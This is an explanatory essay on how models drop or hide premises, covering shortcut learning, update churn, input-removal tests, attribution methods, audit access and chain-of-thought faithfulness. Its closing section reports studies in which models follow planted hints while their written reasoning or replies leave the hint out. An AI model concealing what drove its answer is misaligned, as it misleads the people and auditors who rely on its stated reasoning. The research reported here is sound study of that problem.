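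Within a layer, attention averages the two values that belong together. The average is 0 if they differ and either +1 or −1 if they match. A fixed function then turns 0 into −1 and both +1 and −1 into +1, which gives the product. According to the theorem, one update per stage is enough if each stage uses somewhat more than n² examples (up to a constant factor). For large n, the final model's error on new inputs is then exponentially small with high probability.

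The proof depends heavily on how the model and task were set up. Huang and colleagues trained only the attention weights and fixed everything else, including which level each layer works on. They restricted each position to reading from lower levels, and rounded the weights to whole numbers after every update to stop small errors from building up. The number of relevant inputs must be a power of two and grow in proportion to n.

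Huang and colleagues tested the same simplified design with 30 inputs, 16 of them relevant. The error jumped each time a level disappeared from the examples, then fell back to nearly zero, and the final model was 100% accurate. In its attention maps, each layer concentrated on the two correct values for every product. So a model can internalise its reasoning without losing any premise or step, at least when its designers have built in a place for every step. They point out that applying their schedule to a large language model would require dividing the reasoning into stages, which is difficult without a clear hierarchy like parity's.

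### Training a model to skip steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, shortened the written reasoning instead of removing it. They used three tasks. The first was a form of algebra in which the model had to isolate one unknown in an equation, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual letters and operators. The second was digit-by-digit addition. In the third, the model had to work out which way a traveller was facing after a list of turns from a given starting direction.

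The training loop had four steps:

1. Train a model on full solutions, each with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps".
2. Ask it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps.
3. Keep the solutions that have the requested length and the right answer.
4. Train a new model on these together with the full solutions, and go back to step 2.

At each round, Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the mixed solutions with no instruction about length, to see how many steps it would use. On the algebra task, the first model solved about 8% of problems when told to skip one step, but the share rose to more than 90% over the rounds. On the other two tasks, the first model almost never shortened its solutions when told to, so Liu and colleagues gave it some ready-made shortened solutions to start with.

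After five rounds, Llama 2 averaged 2.43 steps on the algebra task, down from 3.19, while its accuracy barely changed, from 99.87% to 99.80%. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and a smaller model, phi-3-mini, on much harder problems than those in training. For example, the hardest additions used numbers of four to seven digits, while the training problems had at most three. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems after training on full solutions only and after five rounds of skipping.

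| Task | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | phi-3-mini before | phi-3-mini after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Addition | 0.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Directions | 42.0% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 73.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that skipping steps can help a model generalise from easy problems to harder ones, and that the shortened solutions were useful additions to the training data, not merely biased shortcuts. They checked whether extra training alone could explain the gains. On the direction task, a model trained on both full and shortened solutions got 56.2% of the hardest problems right, compared with 34.8% for a model given about the same amount of training on full solutions alone. This is decent evidence that skipping did no harm and sometimes helped. But both models still got most of the hardest algebra and addition problems wrong, so neither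 had reliably learned the general rule.

The shortened output also leaves less to check. To solve A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 in full, the model moves D/F to the other side, then divides by C, by A and by B, writing a line for each step. A two-step solution goes straight from the first of these lines to x = D/F/C/A/B. A reader who knows algebra can redo the three divisions, but can't tell whether the model did them or, if the answer is wrong, which one failed. The training loop kept any solution with the right length and the right answer, so it didn't check whether the model did the divisions.

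A loan model might make a similar jump from payslips and rent straight to "refuse", without giving a figure for the money left over. An applicant could then no longer compare the lender's figure with her own.

### Learning from data that a known rule produced

The experiments so far gave the models correct steps to learn from. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, gave a model only puzzles and answers, and checked whether it had learned the rule that produced the answers. A puzzle might state that Alice is kind and tall, that anyone kind and tall is quiet, and that anyone quiet is brave. The model must decide whether it follows that Alice is brave. The intended rule is to keep applying the if-then statements until nothing new follows, which takes two steps in this example.

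The model was BERT, a language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues showed that it was capable of following the rule when they set its parameters by hand and got a version that solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the normal way on puzzles of up to six steps, generated in two ways. The first method picked facts and if-then statements at random and worked out what followed. The second decided which adjectives would be true and then picked statements that fitted. Both methods could produce every puzzle in the set, and the intended rule was the same.

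A model trained on puzzles from the first method correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step puzzles from that method, but only 57.3% of those from the second, not much better than chance. A model trained on both kinds got 95.6% right on a similar mixture, but its accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the second method.

One of the shortcuts was the number of if-then statements. Adding a statement can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so puzzles with more statements tend to have the answer "yes". Among puzzles from the first method, the answer was "yes" for 92.7% of those with 80 statements and 49.9% of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset in which the number of statements barely predicted the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 88.3% on this dataset. Training a model on the new dataset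 raised accuracy on puzzles from the second method from 57.3% to 68.1%.

The original model therefore relied partly on the count, but most of its accuracy remained, so it must have been using other information too. Removing several cues at once quickly increases the number of puzzles that must be generated. To balance just one combination of three cues, Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 55.6 times as many puzzles as they needed.

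The lender's old files had no applicant whose income and postcode supported different decisions. Zhang and colleagues' training distribution had no such gap, since every puzzle had some chance of appearing. But puzzles that expose a shortcut can be so rare that getting them wrong hardly affects the average loss. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment to argue that developers who want reliable deduction should change the goal of training. The usual goal is to minimise the average loss over some distribution of inputs. In their alternative, exact learning, the goal is to minimise the largest loss over all valid inputs. They acknowledge that this makes no sense for tasks such as image recognition, where only the data defines the right answer. It would make sense for a lender only if a written rule, rather than just old decisions, defined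 the right answer.

### Later results on learning the rule

More recent experiments show the same gap in other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. After researchers trained it further on a few examples of the forces involved, its predictions implied a nonsensical force law instead of Newton's.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained models on chains of logical operations while withholding particular pairs. Accuracy on the chains they had seen was always between 88% and 94%. On four of the withheld pairs, it ranged from 73.2% down to 28.2%. The lowest score involved an operation that discards one bit of its input, so that different inputs give the same result. That left less information in the visible answers to pin down the right rule, much as a rule that sorts many situations into a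 few decisions allows more reasoning shortcuts. (Even 28.2% was well above what simple interpolation from the seen examples achieved.)

Vompa and Tammet (2026) got more encouraging results in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, where they returned to the puzzles of Zhang and colleagues and made two main changes to the training. They added pairs of almost identical puzzles with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between the number of if-then statements and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They also trained the same model to give both direct and step-by-step answers.

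They trained the models only on puzzles from the first method, then tested them on puzzles from the second. For puzzles no larger or deeper than those in training, practice with written steps raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average. The paired puzzles added about 7 points for models that also had this practice and made no clear difference for the others. In deep enough networks, direct answers became nearly as accurate as step-by-step ones, except on puzzles that needed longer proofs than any in training.

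Training that grades only the final answer can sometimes teach a model to work through every step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that transformers trained on suitable data, which had to include some simple cases, learned to follow a chain link by link and solved every test example, including ones more complex than any in training. Shortcuts are therefore not inevitable, but this success depended on researchers knowing the correct rule and choosing training examples to suit it. A lender with a fixed archive of past decisions has much less ability to choose examples this way.

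### How far two equally accurate versions can disagree

A model that has learned a good rule can lose it when developers retrain it. The usual check compares the accuracy of the old and new versions, but this can miss a large change. Suppose both versions are right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on every case if they make the same ten mistakes, but they disagree on 20 cases if none of their mistakes overlap.

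They can't disagree on more than 20 because, as with competing models from a single round of training, the disagreements can't outnumber the combined mistakes. The share of cases on which the output changes is called prediction churn. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the two versions and b is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

churn = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

With error rates of 10%, churn is 20% if b is zero and falls to zero if b is 10%.

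Churn counts every change, including corrections. Backward compatibility counts only whether the new version keeps what the old one got right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Compatibility is 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%, when the two versions make entirely different mistakes. An update that corrects five of the old mistakes and adds no new ones has a churn of 5% and a compatibility of 100%. Another update could correct all ten old mistakes but get wrong five cases that the old version got right. Both updates raise accuracy to 95%, but the second has a churn of 15% and a compatibility of about 94%.

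Neither formula can detect a change in how a model reaches its decisions if the decisions stay the same. If the lender replaces a model that uses income with one that uses postcode, and the two agree on all its old files, churn is zero and compatibility is 100%. Like disagreement between competing models, high churn doesn't prove that a premise was lost.

### What an update does to the people using the model

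People who work with a model learn when to rely on it. Hatherley describes 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues that found updates to the model can disrupt this knowledge and sharply reduce the combined performance of the person and the model. Performance returned to its earlier level as users learned how the new version behaved.

The second update above shows how a more accurate model can make the team less accurate. Suppose the old version's ten mistakes all concerned self-employed applicants. The loan officer has noticed this, so she checks those files herself, and the team gets all 100 cases right. The new version handles self-employed applicants perfectly but makes five mistakes about salaried applicants, which she misses because she has learned to trust the model on those files. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 95%.

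Hatherley argues that users will take longer to adjust if they can't tell how the model's reasoning has changed. This seems plausible, but the findings he cites show a drop and a recovery, not how much of the delay comes from opacity. In the example, a note to check salaried applicants would solve most of the officer's problem, even if nobody could explain why the mistakes had moved to that group.

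### Hatherley's three remedies

Hatherley's first proposal is to explain a decision by comparing it with an actual decision made by a different version of the model. Most existing tools explain only the current model. From them, an applicant might learn that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. From a comparative explanation, she would learn why the new version refused her when the old one approved someone with a matching file.

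This is the only one of the three that directly addresses a change in reasoning. Hatherley notes that developers have given such tools little attention, and that they would probably share the weaknesses of existing explanation methods, which only approximate what a model does. A convincing but wrong account of the change could make users overconfident, and even a correct one gives them more to read. Such a tool also can't help when an update changes how the model reaches its decisions but not the decisions themselves, because there is no pair of conflicting decisions to explain.

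His second proposal is a running report, with a short "update card" for each new version that could list changes in accuracy, training data, known limits and biases. If the developers had measured errors for salaried applicants, a card could have warned the loan officer about that group. But Hatherley points out that developers often fail to revise the documentation they already produce, and that a card for every update becomes impractical if updates arrive every other day. He also doubts that such general information would help with a particular case. A card could list higher accuracy and new training files from more districts but omit that the model no longer used rent, because the developers didn't know.

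The third proposal is compatible updates, in which developers would favour new versions that keep the old version's correct answers, so that users meet fewer surprises. Hatherley cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that higher compatibility tends to reduce an update's gain in accuracy. Measuring compatibility also requires known correct answers, which some fields lack. His example is sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. Where the answers are known, compatibility looks like the best protection for a team that already works well. It doesn't show how the model reasons, though, and a compatible update may keep any shortcut the old version relied on.

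Because of these limits, Hatherley suggests that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. He would accept some loss of accuracy because he thinks the whole team's performance matters more than the model's alone. A loan officer who compared two versions of a short learned rule could see that retraining had removed the rent, but she might still not know why. The suggestion also works only if a readable model is accurate enough.

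### Comparing the inside of two models

If a change in how a model reaches its answers doesn't show in its outputs, the remaining option is to compare the model's internals before and after training. This is easy in the proof by Huang and colleagues, because each stage of training changes one layer and the rounding keeps the layers below it exactly as they were. Comparing the versions from before and after stage 3 would show that the whole difference is in the third layer, and which products that layer had learned to compute. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee that the changes stay in one layer, since an update can change every parameter a little.

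Bai and colleagues provide a more realistic comparison, although they trained their models separately, not as successive versions of one system. Their first model learned multiplication from written steps that disappeared during training. Their second had no written steps, but an added loss term rewarded it for making the running sum ĉₖ available inside the network. The first model reached 100% accuracy and the second 99%, so the two could disagree on only about 1% of products.

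Internally, the new model also paired the right digits and combined the results, but one part of its second layer read all the digits it needed at once. Bai and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as similar but not necessarily the same. Measuring accuracy and churn would have revealed almost none of this difference.

A lender with full access to both versions of its model could borrow these methods and test whether a probe of each version's internal values can recover the money left over. If the probe worked on the old version but failed on the new one, the lender would have good reason to suspect that the new version had stopped calculating that amount. Success on both would be weaker evidence that the new version still used the amount, because a network can contain a value without using it in the decision. The lender would also need to know which intermediate step to look for. Bai and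 colleagues knew this because they knew how multiplication works.

A failed probe could be a false alarm if the lender reused the one it had built for the old version, because networks can store the same information in different arrangements of internal values. Vompa and Tammet saw this when comparing the layers of a single model. Information about each word's role in a puzzle seemed to fade from layer to layer, but much of it reappeared when they rotated the later layers' values to line up with the input. Retraining could rearrange values in a similar way, so the lender would have to align the two versions or build a new probe before concluding that the new version no longer encoded the money left over.

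## Testing from outside by removing inputs and estimating their weight

Probes need a model's internal values, which lenders and hospitals seldom show to outsiders. An auditor may still be able to submit files and read the decisions. She can then run a removal test: she takes a premise out of a file, or changes it, and checks whether the decision moves. If two files differ only in rent and get different decisions, the decision depends on rent, at least for that applicant. (If the model's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's usually do, she has to submit each file several times.)

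An unchanged decision is much weaker evidence, because another input may be enough to produce the same result. Suppose a model approves anyone whose payslips or bank statements show sufficient income, and an applicant has sent both. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone, but deleting both turns the approval into a refusal. The auditor could test every combination, but a file with 20 inputs has over a million of them.

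Removing the rent from an applicant's file may also produce a file unlike any in the training data. Replacing it with a zero means that the applicant lives rent-free, and a blank never appears in training data made up of complete files. If the decision changes, the model does use that field, but it may be responding to the unusual file rather than to the missing rent.

### Language models that never saw the premise

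An early removal test used language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about two thirds of the answers right on SNLI, a standard dataset, where guessing would get about one third.

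The cause was the way people had written the examples. Paid workers saw a premise and made up a hypothesis for each of the three labels. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradicting hypothesis says she is not taking money for them. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding "not", so a model could guess the label from that word. Poliak and colleagues reported similar results in the same year, and *HypoNLI* (2020) adopts their term for the problem, "hypothesis-only bias". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in examples written by language models.

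These classifiers were new models trained without the premise, so they show that a shortcut was available, but not that a model trained on both sentences used it. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested ordinary models with the HANS dataset. It contains pairs such as "The tenant was paid by the landlord" and "The tenant paid the landlord", which share nearly all their words although the first doesn't imply the second. BERT and the other models they tested mostly answered that it did. The models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication, which works well on ordinary examples.

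Training a model to ignore a known shortcut can make it rely more on another that nobody is checking. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in their training data, a telltale word and a matching opening phrase, then used standard methods to train BERT away from the word. On a task about synonyms and antonyms, one method cut the share of predictions that followed the word from 90% to 49%, about chance level. The share that followed the opening phrase rose from 75% to almost 100%. Accuracy on examples with neither cue barely changed. The size of the shift varied with the task and the method, and in a few cases reliance on the second cue fell. A lender that trained its model away from postcode and then tested only for reliance on postcode could miss such a shift.

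### Medical questions without the image

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six of them multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Evidently, many of the questions could be answered from the written case descriptions alone.

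Gu and colleagues then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, against 20% for guessing. The answer options seem to explain much of this gap, because accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The model may have memorised some questions, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct when certain options appear together.

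Without images, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions because it usually refused to answer. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that two small models scored 21.9% without images, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they defaulted to one answer position. Both low scores reflect how the models handle a missing image, so the drop in score is a poor measure of how much they normally use images.

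The wording of the prompt matters as well. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. The models often described the missing image in confident detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers often use prompts like this to weed out questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

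Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, this is strong evidence that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered without the images, but weak evidence that any other model answers them that way.

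A high score without the image also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two versions of a pathology model that score almost the same on one benchmark with images, 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller version drops to 62.1% and the larger only to 86.2%. The larger version may use the image less, or it may just be better at inferring the answer from the text when there is no image, and still use the image when there is one.

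Average accuracy can also hide the effect of removing an input, because answers that become wrong can offset answers that become right. The same can happen when developers compare two versions of a model. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore tests each question from Japanese medical licensing exams with and without its image, and sorts the results into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. This sorting still misses cases where the model switches from one wrong answer to another.

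### Erasing only the evidence

Replacing a medical image with a blank one removes the organ, the instrument and the lighting along with the disease. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used an image-editing model to paint over only the lesion, leaving the rest of the image and the question unchanged. Because the tested model might react to traces of the editing, they also made a control image, in which the same tool filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

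Their measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is

(share of erased images on which the model answers "absent" or refers the case) − (the same share for control images)

A model that always answers "present" scores 0 − 0 = 0. One that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing scores 1 − 1 = 0. Only a model that responds to the lesion itself can score close to 1.

Nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were right on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. With the lesion removed, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None reported a finding on a plain grey image. An auditor who tested only blank images would correctly conclude that the models used the picture, and might also assume that they used the lesion.

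Some of the erasures had failed, however. Two specialists who didn't know which images had been edited checked 36 of the edited ones and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time. With so few images, the true figure could plausibly be between 32% and 56%, but even the low end is a high rate of false reports.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on erased and control images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, and its gap rose to 0.76, while it found about as many real lesions as the commercial models. Then they tried unedited frames from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without. There the trained model had a gap of 0.24, no better than the model they had started from. Training on a removal test can evidently improve the result of that test without making the model rely on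 the evidence in ordinary use. (A later version, trained on unedited images as well, reached 0.61 on frames from a different hospital.)

### The same facts spread over a conversation

A test can also keep every premise and change only how the model receives them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate, and doesn't revise its answer afterward, will give 3 hours.

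Splitting the instructions over several messages lowered performance by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task. Lost information explains little of this drop, since models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score. The models mainly became less reliable. When Laban and colleagues ran the same task ten times, the best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average.

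In the conversations, the models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, so a premise's weight depended partly on its position. Restating every fact in a final message only partly helped GPT-4o. It scored 59.1 when the facts were spread across messages, 76.6 when they were also restated at the end, and 90.9 when it got them all at once, so its earlier replies were probably still interfering.

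*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replacing the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and having it produce the final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. A model's own words therefore account for some of the loss, but deleting them all is not a good general fix.

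The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. Li and colleagues measured losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

Results from more natural conversations are harder to interpret, because a follow-up question may be more difficult than the first one. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% to 68.6%, but the automated judge didn't see some of the evidence from earlier turns. *MIRAGE* (2026) is a partial exception, since it rates GPT-5 as nearly stable in its use of earlier evidence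 as a conversation changes.

Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small Llama model to, among other things, wait for the full request before answering, and raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Turning removals into scores

Removing premises one at a time gives a rough idea of their relative weight. *IMCBench* (2026) did this for medical chatbots and found that safety scores fell by 0.23 without the patient's history and by 0.18 without the image. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order could easily be reversed. The patient also described the problem in words, which made the image partly redundant, so the test measured how much the image added to that description.

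Attribution scores are meant to show how much each input contributed to one decision. LIME, a popular method, creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the scores. If a weighted sum is a poor approximation of the model for files like these, the scores won't mean much.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, accounts for redundancy between inputs. The method starts with no inputs known and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. An input's score is the average change in the output when it is added. In the example with payslips and bank statements, whichever document comes first moves the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore scores 0.5, whereas deleting them one at a time gave both a score of zero.

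The difficulty is defining what it means for an input to be "not known". Suppose a model's output depends on postcode (B) but not on income (A). Both inputs are 0 or 1, each value is equally common, and the two inputs are equal in every file. An applicant with A = B = 1 gets an output of 1, while the average output is 0.5, so the method has 0.5 to divide between the two inputs. One version of the method draws the unknown input from the whole archive, regardless of the known one. Another draws it only from files that match the known input.

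| Known inputs | Average output, drawing from all files | Average output, drawing from matching files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, so income's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Drawing from all files gives income ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0 and postcode the whole 0.5. Drawing from matching files gives income ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 and postcode the same, although the model never reads income.

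The calculation with matching files would also give 0.25 each for a model that used only income, so it can't distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. It measures how much each input reveals about the output, which is useful to know but doesn't help find a lost premise. Drawing from all files gives the right answer here, but it requires running the model on applicants with A = 1 and B = 0, who don't exist in the archive. Training doesn't control how a neural network behaves on such files, so the scores may partly reflect behaviour that never affects anyone.

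The result also depends on whether the test examines the score or the decision. In the two-weight model that gradient descent produced, income affects the score but never the decision. When the Shapley method draws from all files, it gives income a tenth of the credit for the score and none for the approval. An applicant who saw only the figure for the score would think her income had helped get her approved.

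### Scores that disagree, and a limit on all of them

In a 2022 paper, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on real datasets. They found that popular methods often disagreed about the same decision, which they named "the disagreement problem". One of their measures is the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods have in common. If one method lists postcode, rent and age, and another lists postcode, income and savings, agreement is one third. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between methods, so many used a personal favourite.

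Two methods can disagree without either being broken. Both versions of the Shapley value above are correct, but they calculate different things. However, if a lender is free to pick the method, it can choose which explanation the applicant sees.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods whose input scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output, and that score a sum of two models by adding each input's scores from the separate models. Shapley-based methods have both properties. For flexible models such as neural networks, these scores can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small rise in income would raise the model's output for a given applicant.

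A model whose only input is income shows why. If the scores must add up to the output minus the average output, income's score is that difference, whether the output is rising, flat or falling at the applicant's own income. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the question is precise, there is a straightforward alternative, which is to change the income slightly and run the model again. The theorems don't imply that every attribution score misleads. If the model is a plain weighted sum, income's score is its weight times the gap between the applicant's income and the average, so someone who knows whether her income is above or below average can work out the direction. But the scores alone don't show whether the model is that simple.

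### What an explanation gives a refused applicant

A loan applicant may be unable to show that a refusal was wrong, even if she has an accurate explanation and her intuitions about lending are sound. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove this for three common explanation methods in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar file that would have got a different decision. If an applicant learns that she would have been approved with £10 more income, she may reasonably object that such similar people deserve the same answer, but this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the hypothetical approval. LIME gives her weaker grounds to object. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong somewhere near her file, but the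 error may not affect any decision. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same, also point only to an error somewhere nearby. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could accept all of this and still stand by the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would count for more:

- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains other models by the same process and reports how they decide her case. If 30 out of 100 approve her and 70 refuse, then whichever answer is right, at least 30% of them are wrong about her.
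- **Wrong facts.** She finds that the lender recorded her rent incorrectly, submits the corrected figure and gets an approval.
- **Missing facts.** She shows something that the model never considered and that settles the matter, such as proof that her rent is about to end.

The first of these is only a probability, and it doesn't address a shortcut that all the models share. Correcting a wrong fact can change the decision only if the model uses that fact. If the lender's model has dropped rent, correcting the rent figure will have no effect, and the applicant may conclude that the mistake was harmless.

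### What different levels of access allow

Auditors can learn more than applicants because they can submit many files, but how much more depends on what the lender shows them. If the lender uses the small loan formula, with its three weights and a constant, an auditor who sees the scores can recover all four numbers from four well-chosen files. Even if she sees only approvals and refusals, she can measure how heavily the formula weights rent relative to income. She raises the rent on an approved file until it is refused, then adds £100 to the income and finds the new rent at which it is refused. That rent will be £100 higher if the formula weights rent and income equally, and £200 higher if it gives rent half the weight of income.

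This works because the exchange rate is the same for every applicant. In a neural network it can differ between applicants, so the auditor learns only about the files she tried and others like them. If two files that differ only in rent get different decisions, she has proved that rent can matter, but she can't practically test enough files to prove that it never does.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than this. Applied to the lender, the levels of access they distinguish look roughly like this:

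| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds for finding a lost premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Proof that a premise matters in particular cases |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Signs of influence too small to change the decision |
| White-box | Parameters, internal values and gradients | A directed search for revealing files, and tests inside the network |
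| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Evidence of which shortcuts the data allowed |

Gradients make the search much faster because they show which small changes to a file would change the output most. White-box access also lets the auditor retrain a copy of the model and see how easily its behaviour shifts. Companies worry that outsiders with this much access could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on site or through a controlled connection, without taking a copy away.

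The training data may be the most useful item for the postcode problem. If it contains no applicant whose income and postcode suggest different decisions, the auditor knows to submit files in which they do. With black-box access alone, she would have to suspect that postcode mattered before she could choose those files.

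## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer

If the lender uses a language model that writes out its reasoning, an auditor can read that reasoning as well as the files and decisions. The model might write that an applicant earns £2,400 a month and pays £1,400 in rent, that this leaves £1,000, and that the lender's threshold is £1,200, so it refuses the loan. The auditor can check each line against the file without access to the model's internals. But she can't tell from the text whether the subtraction led to the refusal. The model might have refused because of the applicant's postcode and written the subtraction anyway.

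A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. It is less faithful if it leaves out something that affected the answer, such as the postcode, or includes steps that didn't, such as a subtraction whose result the model never used. Researchers call a written step load-bearing if its content affects the answer.

Written reasoning can raise a model's accuracy even if the answer doesn't depend on what the steps say. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. The extra text apparently allowed the models to do more computation.

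### Planting a hint

One way to catch an omission is to create the influence yourself:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

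Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they ordered the answer options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

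In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, in settings where using a hint raised the reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

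*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. For the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

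DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the two tests, and the judge applied a broader standard. The higher figure is therefore not evidence of progress.

These models write their reasoning separately from their reply to the user. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The replies might also leave out the hint because they are short and people rarely ask for a list of influences. Either way, a loan applicant, for example, who sees only the lender's final letter would learn much less than an auditor who reads the reasoning.

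A good score on planted hints is also weak evidence that a model discloses other influences. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The written reasoning of a lender's model could reliably mention a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, but never mention an applicant's postcode even when it affects the decision.

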